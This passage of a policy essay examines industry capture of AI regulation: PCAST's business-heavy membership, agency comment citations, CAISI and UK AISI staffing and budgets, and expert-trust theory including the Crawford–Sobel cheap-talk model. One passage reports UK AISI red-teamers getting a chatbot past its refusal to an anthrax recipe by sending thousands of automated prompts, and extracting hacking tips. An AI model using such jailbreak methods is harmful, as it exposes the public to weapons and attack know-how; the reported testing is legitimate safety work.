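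Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews online in January and February 2024. Two were with congressional staffers (one current, one former), five with academics and researchers, and ten with people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most interviewees were in the United States, with a few in Europe and Britain. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI.

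In each 40- to 60-minute interview, Wei showed the expert a table of ways companies can influence policy and asked whether any were missing and which mattered most in AI. Two of the co-authors then read the transcripts and recorded which mechanisms each expert had called important.

| Mechanism | What it means | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Influencing which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
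| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing policy through universities and think tanks | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Status | Gaining deference through prestige or technical reputation | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing policy through the press | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Giving money or favours to politicians | 4 |
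| Information overload | Submitting more than officials can assess | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying or disrupting the process | 1 |

Wagner's own mechanism, information overload, came up only once, in the example of the many industry comments on a risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST.

These counts show what well-informed people worry about, not how often companies do any of these things or whether it works. Showing people a list also makes them more likely to mention what is on it. The researchers found their interviewees through lists of experts, web searches and referrals, and many interviewees worked for organisations that compete with companies for officials' attention. None worked at an AI developer at the time, so none could say from a current job there what the companies were trying to achieve. No regulator in the United States, Britain or the EU was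 yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so the experts could only guess at how companies would influence enforcement.

Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured US AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that they had. Claims about access are better documented. Wei and colleagues cite a count by the campaign group Public Citizen, which found that industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. One interviewee said that 77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI that year were with industry. These figures come from records, but they measure companies' contact with officials, not what the companies got from it.

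### The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology

The most prominent recent example of industry access is the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), an American advisory body. On 25 March 2026 the White House named the council's first 13 members, 12 of them from business. They include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, Jensen Huang of the chip maker NVIDIA and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The only university researcher is John Martinis, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist.

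The Council shows whom a government may choose as advisers when no rule requires them to be independent. It cannot show what happens when a regulator depends on volunteers, because it advises the President and does not regulate. Rock-Torcivia (2026) notes in *Billionaires, chip makers and one physicist* that it has no formal power to make decisions. Its members are volunteers who receive travel expenses and a daily allowance but no pay. These terms are set by the order that created the Council, published in the Federal Register as *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025).

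Earlier councils had more academic scientists. In Trump's first term the Council had seven, along with six people from industry, and under Joe Biden 19 of its 28 members were academic researchers, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires—and just one scientist*. Taylor (2026) writes in *White House Announces PCAST Members* that industry members used to be mostly heads of research or chief technology officers, who know the science and are a step removed from running the business. Most of the new industry members are current or former chief executives.

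All 13 members have a financial interest in the growth of AI, according to R&D World's *All 13 of Trump's first science advisors have a financial stake* (2026). This is a loose standard, and some members' interests are much more direct than others'. Two run nuclear energy companies, which presumably benefit from AI growth only if data centres need more electricity. By contrast, Oracle, the only company with two seats, has an AI infrastructure partnership with OpenAI worth more than $300 billion over five years. Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group, said of the members: "What they lack in scientific credentials, they make up for in conflicts of interest."

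The first half of that remark is unfair to several of them. Brin, Huang and Lisa Su, head of the chip maker AMD, belong to the National Academy of Engineering, which announced their appointment in *NAE Members Appointed to President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026). Su has a doctorate in electrical engineering from MIT and also served on Biden's Council. Laura Greene, a physicist who served under Biden, told Scientific American that Su and Martinis were outstanding in both science and technology.

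Another, broader defence is that if the goal is for America to lead in AI, it makes sense to ask people who have built large technology companies. David Sacks, the Council's co-chair, described the members as among the world's most accomplished leaders in science and technology, and said their recommendations would ensure that America "leads – and wins" in AI, as MeriTalk reported. Kenny Evans, a science policy specialist at Rice University, said the Council's membership has always reflected the president's priorities. The members' ties, such as Zuckerberg's to Meta, are hardly secret. Trump can also appoint up to 11 more people, who could change the balance.

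This defence works better for questions about helping the industry grow than for questions about controlling it. It also depends on the members speaking for the whole industry. Goldman (2026), in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*, points out that the first list left out Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and anyone from Microsoft. Companies with a seat could use it against rivals without one, which is the danger Stigler and Dickinson describe.

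#### Legal status and waivers

It is unclear which ethics rules bind PCAST's members. In Trump's first term, the council's 2019 charter made members special government employees, who are subject to the conflict-of-interest statute. The 2025 order does not name a category, but it describes the outside members as "distinguished individuals and representatives from sectors outside of the Federal Government". That wording leaves room to treat some of them as representative members, who are not subject to the statute.

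If the members are special government employees again, Huang would probably need a waiver to advise on exports of NVIDIA's chips. The order mentions no waivers for members, and neither do Taylor, Scientific American or FedScoop's *Trump taps Mark Zuckerberg, Larry Ellison for science, tech advisory panel*, which all reported the appointments. Sacks did receive White House ethics waivers in his earlier role as Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In September, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025) published a letter in which members of Congress questioned whether he had worked more than the 130 days a year that the law allows. Warren and a colleague in the House had also proposed a bill under which ethics waivers would need the approval of the government's ethics office.

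The order also leaves open whether the Federal Advisory Committee Act applies to the Council. A 2025 Federal Register notice lists the Council among the federal advisory committees the President was continuing, which suggests that the usual rules on open meetings and public records apply.

#### The Council's work on AI

Rock-Torcivia reported in March that the Council's first recommendations were due within 90 days, while MeriTalk reported that the White House had announced no timeline. A more definite assignment came on 15 October, when a White House task force on AI held its first official meeting and agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the Council, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The report is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". The task force has 120 days to advise on how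 the government should handle AI.

Google and Meta both develop advanced models, so Brin and Zuckerberg are now among the people advising on how far developers should be held responsible for their models. This assignment supports the capture argument better than any the Council had when Trump named its members. However, Council members usually write little of its reports. Subcommittees do most of the work, and staff from the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research centre, largely prepare the text. Members probably have more influence over which questions the report addresses and which conclusions it keeps.

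### What companies put in writing

The Council is one case, and critics might have picked it because it looks so bad. In a much broader study from November 2026, Tran and colleagues at the University of Washington examined public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies. They wanted to find out what evidence each kind of commenter gives regulators.

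The researchers began with 13,698 comments and removed those shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, along with near-identical comments from mass campaigns. This left 2,664. They then used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract the citations. In a check against comments labelled by hand, the model found about 90% of the sentences that cited something, and about 82% of the sentences it picked out were correct. The researchers sorted the cited sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites.

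Longer comments tend to contain more citations, so the researchers used a statistical model to compare comments of equal length. The model also adjusted for organisations that comment repeatedly and for differences between dockets (the files that agencies open for each proposal). A business comment of typical length had about four citations. The table compares the other groups with business, which is set at 1.

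| Commenter | All citations | Research articles |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 1 | 1 |
| University | 2.4 | 8.2 |
| Civil society | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Government | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | 1.1 (no clear difference) |
| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Businesses did not cite their own work more than others did, although Tran and colleagues had also expected this, as food companies had done so in an earlier study of public health consultations. More than half of all commenters cited themselves at least once, but just 38 commenters made 55% of the self-citations. Thirteen of these were civil society organisations, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations or coalitions. Businesses did stand out for citing their own preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed. Preprints made up 64% of the research they cited from their own organisations, compared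 with 38% for universities. That figure is based on only 117 citations.

Companies' comments contain less technical evidence than those of universities and civil society groups, and they rely mostly on websites. This counts against information capture through comments, at least in AI, because companies that were winning in the way Wagner describes should be submitting unusually large amounts of technical evidence.

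Comparing comments of equal length doesn't rule out Wagner's argument, because her argument is about the total volume of material and the comparison removes part of that volume. Businesses were the largest group, with 709 comments. The researchers also left out appended reports, which might contain some of the extra material, although only 165 submissions had more than one attachment. Citations are also an imperfect measure of technical information. A company can describe its own unpublished tests without citing anything, and officials would find those claims harder to check than a journal article. Trade associations, which often speak for companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, so some firms may leave the detailed argument to them.

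Tran and colleagues also did not measure whether any of the comments changed a rule, because many of the proposals had not yet led to one. The earlier research they cite, on other subjects, is mixed. Several studies found that businesses had more influence on final rules than other commenters, but a study of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

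The study offers even less evidence about private access, because it covers only what companies were willing to publish under their own names. A company head who can talk to the President may not need to put much effort into a comment. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. If companies captured regulators only through dinners and private meetings, no analysis of comments would detect it.

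### What would prove capture

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argued in 2013 that a rule matching what one group wants does not by itself show capture. The rule may be good policy, or officials may have wanted it anyway. Wei and colleagues drew partly on his work for their definition of capture, which requires both harm to the public interest and industry influence that caused it.

If PCAST recommended light rules for AI developers and the President agreed, that would suit Meta and Google, but it would not by itself show that they had influenced him. Trump signed an order to override state AI rules in December 2025, three months before he named the council's members, arguing that companies must be free to innovate "without cumbersome regulation", according to Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*. He may have appointed people who already agreed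 with him. Companies might have influenced him earlier by other routes, but that would need separate evidence.

Harm to the public interest is also hard to establish when people disagree about what the public interest is. The experts in the 2024 interviews together named 14 goals for AI regulation, including innovation and competitiveness. Preventing harm was the only goal that most of them named.

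A government can still limit companies' access without meeting Carpenter's standard, just as a judge has to step aside from a relative's case without proof that she would rule unfairly. But anyone who says that capture has happened needs to show what the advisers changed. For the Council's report on AI risk, the best evidence would be the drafts. If the institute's staff proposed requiring developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models, the members removed that requirement without a good technical reason, and the White House then left it out of its policy, that would be much stronger evidence of capture than the members' wealth.

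## The case for hiring the expertise instead

A government that worries about its outside advisers' ties could employ the experts itself. People who favour this think staff can do things for an agency that even the most honest volunteers can't, though they don't expect staff to know everything.

An agency can tell its staff what to work on and when. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3, and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. The US centre CAISSI and UK AISI jointly tested its hacking ability and published the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), released by NIST, CAISSI's parent body. In one test the model had to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best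 American models, but it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attack. Few volunteers could have dropped their other work to do this testing within a week.

Staff are also easier to hold accountable than volunteers. A legislature can question the official in charge of a test, and a manager can discipline an employee who does it badly, but a volunteer who gives careless advice mostly risks not being asked again. Rishi Sunak, who founded UK AISI as prime minister, says in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework." He thinks checking their work is a job for democratic institutions.

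Staff who stay for several years learn things that nobody writes down, such as which test set-up revealed a model's abilities last time, or which of a company's past assurances turned out to be true. When an adviser leaves after a fortnight, the regulator loses most of what she learned in this way.

An agency needs some experts of its own even to use outside advice well. Someone has to notice that a problem calls for a virologist, write a question she can answer, and check whether her answer addresses the problem. IFP argues that the US government has too few of these people. Companies keep much of what they know secret from competitors, and the rest circulates among specialists rather than federal agencies. Briefings for policymakers are rare and tend to be "high-level and sanitized". Some questions are also unsuitable for most volunteers, such as whether the AI systems on the government's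 classified networks have flaws an attacker could exploit.

### What $84 million would buy

IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to be fully equipped for all the work assigned to it in the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, and $26 million a year for a limited version that still did useful work. About $15 million is available in fiscal 2026. IFP based its estimates on conversations with people at AI evaluation organisations and on staffing at similar bodies, including UK AISI.

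IFP estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year. It multiplies a typical salary of $195,200 by 1.8, a figure based on the ratio of NIST's internal operating costs to its salaries. IFP applies the same rate to everyone, and accepts that this overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers.

| Work | Annual cost, full version | Examples |
|---|---|---|
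| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million | Hiring leading researchers, running hackathons, joint research with the defence research agency DARPA |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million | Tests for help with weapons, hidden backdoors and resistance to attack |
| Monitoring AI and running the tests | $13.7 million | Testing American and foreign models, tracking how other countries use AI |
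| Sharing findings and coordinating | $10.2 million | International standards, work with companies on security |
| Everything else | About $32 million | Managers and support staff, overheads, outside contracts, computing |

IFP sets the budget for outside contracts and grants at 10% of the cost of staff and overheads. Working backwards from IFP's percentages gives a staff of about 190 for the full version and just under 60 for the limited one. The full version would also spend about $7 million a year on outside expertise.

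The limited centre could check new models for the most serious dangers and write baseline standards. It could not do much with the intelligence agencies, or help set up a planned service through which banks and utilities would report AI-enabled attacks so that others could protect themselves. Even this proposal leaves a good deal of work to people the government doesn't employ. Neither version would have many people testing models' general abilities, because IFP thinks companies already do this well. IFP also keeps the team working on backdoors small, partly because outsiders can do much of that research.

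Two of IFP's assumptions look optimistic. It expects a test to run for many years before needing a major update, which would free its engineers for other work. But by the time of the Kimi K3 assessment, four publicly released American or other closed models had completed the same simulated network attack, the best in seven attempts out of ten. If tests stop being useful within a year or two, the engineers will have to keep writing new ones. IFP also assumes a flat pay rate, but paying 20 senior researchers an extra $1 million each, which would still be modest by the standards of the top AI companies, would add almost a quarter to the full budget.

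Congress is some way from providing this much. The administration requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, close to IFP's limited version, but drew up that request before two new models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed a large jump in hacking ability. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican whose bill would give the centre a basis in law, told a July hearing that the centre would eventually need close to $100 million a year. His bill provides $20 million. FedScoop reports that he withdrew an amendment for $100 million because nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre would need. Transformer gives a different reason, a House rule that bars such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the committee in charge of spending.

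### Britain's institute as a model

UK AISI's budget of £66 million a year, about $88 million at the exchange rate The New York Times used, is already roughly what IFP wants for CAISSI. But UK AISI pays less than IFP's plan assumes. Its maximum salary below senior leadership, £145,000, is almost exactly IFP's figure for a typical technical employee in Washington.

The AI Security Institute has nevertheless hired people whom AI companies would want. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, led the governance team at OpenAI. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, according to the institute. One of its job advertisements mentions colleagues from Anthropic. The New York Times found that many staff had given up multimillion-dollar pay packages. Xander Davies, who leads the team that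 attacks models' safeguards, came from Harvard and chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco.

The staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested. In May, a New York Times reporter watched four staff members try to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. The chatbot refused at first, but after they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, it produced a list of equipment and a step-by-step recipe. The team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The team passes such findings to the companies, which try to fix the problem and report back.

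The institute was also the only government body outside the United States to test Anthropic's Mythos when the company announced it in April, and it published findings six days later. Transformer compared the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic released with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable. The documents list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is good evidence that public employees can find flaws that the developers had missed or not fixed. It is weaker evidence that the American staff are less able, because the companies decide what to include and CAISI may have reported flaws privately.

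The British institute has limits that more hiring would not remove. According to The New York Times, its researchers do not receive information about how companies train their top models. The institute claims "privileged access to their development approaches", so it may learn something about training, but probably only what companies choose to share. It also keeps much of its research private. It still uses outside experts: it offers more than £15 million in research grants, and its advisory board includes Yoshua Bengio, who also sits on the EU's Scientific Panel.

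### Staff who come from AI companies

People hired from AI companies can bring conflicts of interest into government. A former employee may own shares in the company whose model she is testing, or be reluctant to embarrass her old colleagues. UK AISI's most detailed published answer to this problem is about its chair, Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and early backer of Anthropic.

*Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, sets out the terms he agreed with the department when he became chair in June 2023. He sold his shares in three AI companies, Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, at their June 2023 value, so he could not gain from anything that happened after he became chair. He arranged to receive no personal profit from his shares in a fourth, Stability AI. He also agreed to step aside from purchasing decisions involving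 companies he had a financial interest in, and not to share what he learned as chair with his outside businesses.

This was expensive. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and The New York Times reported in May 2026 that it could soon be worth $900 billion. At that price, £100,000 of shares would have grown to more than £22 million, ignoring any dilution by later investors. Hogarth said that he has a mortgage and that the decision was far from trivial.

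Selling the shares removed the clearest conflict, but Hogarth kept his job as a partner at Plural, an investment firm. He takes no part in Plural's decisions about companies directly within the institute's scope. A full-time employee would normally have to give up an outside job like that, which is one advantage of hiring over part-time appointments. But a researcher who arrived from OpenAI with shares would need terms similar to Hogarth's, and the terms on the department's page apply only to him, so they don't establish what she would have to sell.

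Rules about shares can't remove loyalty to former colleagues or the hope of a future job. Some UK AISI staff call their time there a "tour of duty", and Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, used the same phrase when he told Congress how he wanted to recruit for CAISI. Short stays make it easier to attract people who could earn far more elsewhere. But they also weaken the argument that staff will stay long enough to learn, and staff may be testing a company they hope to join. A government can make people wait before they join a company they have tested, but a long wait would put off many of the people it most wants to hire. The evidence von Knebel reviewed from other industries is mixed on whether such moves make officials softer or tougher.

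Supporters of hiring can fairly reply that outside advisers have the same ties and that governments have less control over them. A government can see an employee's daily work, move her to another project and require her to sell her shares, but it can't do most of this with a professor who attends four meetings a year.

### Political control of the US centre

Employees have another weakness, which is that politicians control their jobs, budgets and publications. CAISSI has had trouble with all of these in 2026.

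In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of the centre. Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. If so, his past tie to an AI company mattered because the government disliked the company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a Commerce Department official said that Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. ABC News reported that it still had not done so by 8 November, and that Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, was also running the centre.

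In June, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre was to keep testing models internally. Under the order, the Treasury and two security agencies were to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, which some officials thought duplicated the centre's work.

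Members of both parties objected. The Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios that published tests help American researchers and show businesses which Chinese models are unsafe. In an August letter released by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), the Democrat Ro Khanna asked the Commerce Secretary why the centre had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. In its own plan, the administration had told the centre to study this and publish its findings "as appropriate".

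The centre has continued to publish research since the June order, so ABC News's November report that it had stopped was too broad. It has published assessments of at least three Chinese models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2) since the order. NIST (2026) released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July. NIST's list of the centre's publications also includes new guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, which is open for comment until February 2027. The list has no new assessment devoted to an American model.

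This may be for security reasons, since a detailed report on the strongest American models might help attackers. But the public then learns about flaws in foreign products and not in those of companies with access to the president. An outside academic who found the same flaws could have published them, unless she had signed a confidentiality agreement.

The White House has since become more involved in the centre's daily work. In October it planned to bring in three of the centre's senior officials to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The informal reporting line that ABC News described a month later, citing two former government officials, was probably part of the same change. Critics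 fear that the White House could soften or bury the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think the change could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

The second view is reasonable. Leung has served as both the British prime minister's AI adviser and UK AISI's technology chief, and Transformer thinks such links help explain why the institute has more influence than its American counterpart, CAISI. CAISI's distance from the White House did not help it much in June, when the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The centre seems to have tested the technology days earlier, and Fall was briefed on Anthropic's abilities, but Transformer found that the decision came mainly from a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders. Employing experts did not guarantee that anyone would consult them. In Britain, the institute's closeness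 to the prime minister has not stopped it from publishing flaws in leading models.

Replacing staff with volunteers would not remove political control either. Trump chose the members of PCAST, and the European Commission chooses the Scientific Panel and decides whose terms to renew. An outside adviser keeps her main job if a government drops her, so she can be blunter. But staff can keep work going through political change. Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that the centre kept testing models after Trump took office, though people had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI. It was still testing them after two changes of name and the loss of two directors within three months.

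Obernolte's bill would write the centre's duties into law, making it harder for a president to abolish it or quietly give its work to someone else. It also calls for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST, to another part of the Commerce Department or into a separate agency within the department. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to another department, because Commerce exists to promote economic growth and might not welcome bad news about a successful American product.

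### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once had its own technical body, the Office of Technology Assessment, which was better protected from the president. Congress created the office in 1972 to study subjects such as energy, medicine and weapons for its committees. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw the office and approved its studies.

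For each major study, the office's permanent staff assembled a panel of academics, company representatives and other interested people. The panel helped define the questions and criticised drafts, and other outside experts reviewed the text. But the staff wrote the report, and the office took responsibility for it. Panel members did not have to agree with the conclusions and could not veto them. If a company's engineer objected to a finding, a member of the office's staff who knew the subject had to decide whether the objection was valid.

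Under this arrangement, the office did not have to choose between hiring experts and consulting volunteers, and it cost little, a bit over $20 million a year by the end. But the arrangement did not protect the office from Congress. Republicans won both houses in the 1994 elections, promised to cut spending, and ended the office's funding in 1995, though they never repealed the 1972 law. A statute for CAISSI would not protect it from this either, because Congress would still set the centre's funding each year.

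## Whether officials can judge advice they cannot check

An official who cannot test an AI model has to rely on what others say it can do. If she can tell good advice from bad in some other way, volunteers are useful to her even when some of them are biased. Otherwise, she needs strict rules on who may advise her, or colleagues who can check the advice. Philosophers and economists studied this problem long before anyone regulated AI.

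### Trusting an expert without the evidence

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that people can rationally rely on experts whose evidence they could never understand. Suppose a biosecurity researcher has good evidence that an AI model would help someone make a weapon. An official doesn't have that evidence, but she has good reasons to think the researcher does, because he has run the tests and other specialists respect his work. For Hardwig, this gives her a good reason to believe his conclusion. This reason is odd because it shows only that the researcher knows what he is talking about and adds nothing to the case against the AI model. He may be relying on a colleague, but the chain has to end with someone who has the evidence.

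Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists collected the data, and the team examined more than two million photographs to find 47 events of the kind it wanted. No author could have done the work alone, and many could not have explained how their colleagues reached a given number. AI evaluators divide labour in a similar way, on a smaller scale.

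Hardwig concludes from this that the official may raise objections but has to let the expert decide whether they are any good, and may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems right to her. He allows exceptions if she has reason to think that the expert is biased, lying, covering for colleagues or giving in to pressure from the rest of the field. He adds that these suspicions matter more to a layperson than to another expert, who can test the argument and find the mistake. A regulator with a strong technical team can therefore make some use of a biased adviser's work, but one without such a team needs to know about the bias before it listens to the adviser.

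In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi doubts that experts deserve so much deference, citing evidence that they are open to much the same cognitive biases as novices and that their judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more accurate. This evidence counts more against AI advice that depends on such judgements, such as a prediction of how criminals will use a model in two years' time. It counts less against a measurement, such as a report that the model completed a simulated attack in four of ten attempts, which a novice could not have made at all.

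Hardwig gives little help to an official whose experts disagree. He thinks she should suspend belief or, if she can't, accept that she is choosing on grounds that are not rational. A regulator often can't usefully suspend belief, because if it does nothing, the company releases the model.

### Two experts who disagree

Suppose a company plans to let anyone download a new model. A biosecurity researcher tells an official that the model is dangerous enough to restrict, and a machine-learning professor tells her that it isn't. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) thought that a novice in this position can sometimes have good grounds for trusting one expert over the other without becoming an expert herself. He listed five kinds of evidence she might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, other people's assessments of their competence, their interests and biases,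 and their track records.

The arguments are hard to use because most of what the two experts say is "esoteric", Goldman's word for statements that only a specialist can assess. The official doesn't know whether a score of 40% on a virology test is alarming, but she can still follow the exchange. If the professor cites the low score, the researcher replies that the testers gave the model no search tools, and the professor never answers, the researcher seems to be winning. Goldman counts this as indirect evidence that the researcher knows more.

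An expert's fluency in answering objections is fairly weak evidence that the advice is sound. Fluency can come from coaching, which a large company can afford. A company's engineer can also meet any objection with results from unpublished tests that nobody else can dispute. When two experts disagree, the official could ask them to reply to each other in writing, which would at least reduce the advantage of answering quickly.

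Formal credentials, such as a doctorate, are one kind of assessment of competence. Goldman points out that credentials rest on agreement, since examiners pass candidates who have mastered the methods and facts that the examiners accept. If a whole field is wrong about something, officials cannot detect the error from its qualifications. He cites Robyn Dawes, who found in his critique of the mental health professions that people with impressive credentials had doubtful expertise. In AI, a doctorate from ten years ago is also weak evidence that someone can test today's agents.

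Credentials can't settle the whole question, because whether a model is "dangerous enough to restrict" is partly a value judgement. A virologist may know how much a model would help an attacker, but has no special authority on how much risk the public should accept in return for a useful product. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* for more technical expertise in AI governance, but accept that governance also involves value-laden decisions. An official can ask the experts to estimate the danger, then decide herself whether to restrict the model. Some of the disagreement may then disappear, if the professor and the researcher agree about what the model can do and differ only about how to respond.

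Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of the five. Few people can predict an eclipse, but anyone can see whether an astronomer's prediction was right. Similarly, an official who can't predict what AI models will do can check whether someone else predicted it correctly. If a researcher said a year ago that models would soon break into a particular simulated network, and they did, that counts in the researcher's favour.

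Judging experts by their past predictions works badly for the predictions that matter most to a regulator. If an official restricts a model and no attack follows, she can't tell whether the restriction prevented one or the model was harmless. An expert who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2% is not wrong if it doesn't happen. An expert can also be right by luck. Goldman notes that a correct answer is more impressive when there were countless possible answers, as with landing a spacecraft on the Moon, but the question of whether a model is dangerous has only two. If 60 people each guessed at random on five such questions, about two of them would probably get all five right.

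Finally, the official can compare the two experts' interests. Goldman says that she may put more trust in an expert who has no reason to mislead her than in one who does. He cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Interests are also relatively easy for a novice to find out. But often both experts have interests at stake. The professor may have a company grant, and the researcher may work for an organisation that raises money by warning about AI.

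A later paper, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic than Goldman about whether novices can reliably get from doubt to a better-justified view when experts conflict. This seems too pessimistic for a regulator. Unlike an ordinary novice, a regulator can demand written predictions from experts and review them a year later, or pay for a new test on the point in dispute.

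### What a biased adviser can credibly say

An official may still have reason to listen to an adviser she knows is biased. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much an official can learn from an expert whose preferences differ from her own. In their model, only the adviser knows the truth, and the adviser can say anything without penalty. The official can't verify what she hears, but she knows how biased the adviser is.

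In the simplest version, the truth is a number from 0 to 1. Here it can stand for how tightly the official would restrict an AI model if she knew everything the adviser knows. Before she gets advice, she thinks every value is equally likely. She wants her decision to match the truth, and her loss is the square of the distance between them. The adviser wants the decision to be higher than the truth by a fixed amount b, the bias. A safety researcher slightly more cautious than the official might have a bias of 0.1, so when the truth is 0.5, he wants a decision of 0.6.

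The adviser can't credibly report the exact number. If the official believed him, he would say 0.6 when the truth was 0.5. She would expect this and subtract 0.1, so he would add 0.2, and so on until his numbers meant nothing. A game theory lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of an adviser who favours military intervention. He tells the president that this particular conflict is very serious, without saying that he is an interventionist.

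Vaguer reports can still be credible. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium, where neither side would gain by behaving differently, the adviser reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in. With a bias of 0.1, for example, there can be two ranges, "low" for anything below 0.3 and "high" for anything above it. The official chooses the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". If the truth is exactly 0.3, the researcher wants 0.4, which is equally far from both choices. Below 0.3 he prefers to report "low" and above it he prefers "high", so he has no reason to lie. If the split were anywhere else, he would sometimes gain by reporting the wrong range.

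Even this crude advice from a biased researcher removes more than 60% of the official's expected squared error. With no advice, that error is 1/12, or about 0.083. With two grades, the truth is in the low range 30% of the time, where the average squared error is 0.3²/12, and in the high range 70% of the time, where it is 0.7²/12. The overall average is about 0.031.

The number of possible grades depends on the adviser's bias, b. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) shows that the adviser has no reason to lie at any boundary only if each range is 4b wider than the one below it. If the lowest of N ranges has width w, the widths add up to Nw + 2N(N−1)b, which must equal 1. Since w must be more than zero, 2N(N−1)b must be less than 1, which limits how large N can be. *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017) derives the same limit.

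| Bias (b) | Most grades possible | Official's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.083 |

An adviser with a bias of 0.25 can give only one grade, because 2N(N−1)b for two grades is exactly 1. The official therefore learns nothing from him, even if he knows everything about the AI model and they agree that more dangerous models need tighter restrictions. She may learn nothing from a less biased adviser either, because there is always another equilibrium in which she ignores whatever he says and he therefore has no reason to say anything useful.

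The grades also differ in how informative they are, which is useful to officials. The cautious researcher's "low" narrows the truth down to 30% of the scale, while his "high" leaves 70% of it open. For a company engineer who wants restrictions looser by 0.1, the split is at 0.7, so "high" is the narrower grade. A warning from the engineer is therefore much more informative than a reassurance, and the reverse is true of the researcher.

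Vagueness hurts the adviser too. In Wolitzky's version, the adviser's expected loss is the official's expected squared error plus b², so he would be better off if she could believe exact reports. This gives an honest company a reason to want outsiders to verify its test results.

If the official let the researcher decide, he would always choose the truth plus 0.1. Her squared error would then be 0.01, a third of what it is when she takes his advice and decides for herself. In this version, handing over the decision works better than asking for advice until the bias reaches about 0.29. The law usually doesn't let regulators hand over their decisions, and doing so would be unwise when they are unsure of the bias. But this result may help explain why officials let outsiders draft technical documents such as the EU's code of practice.

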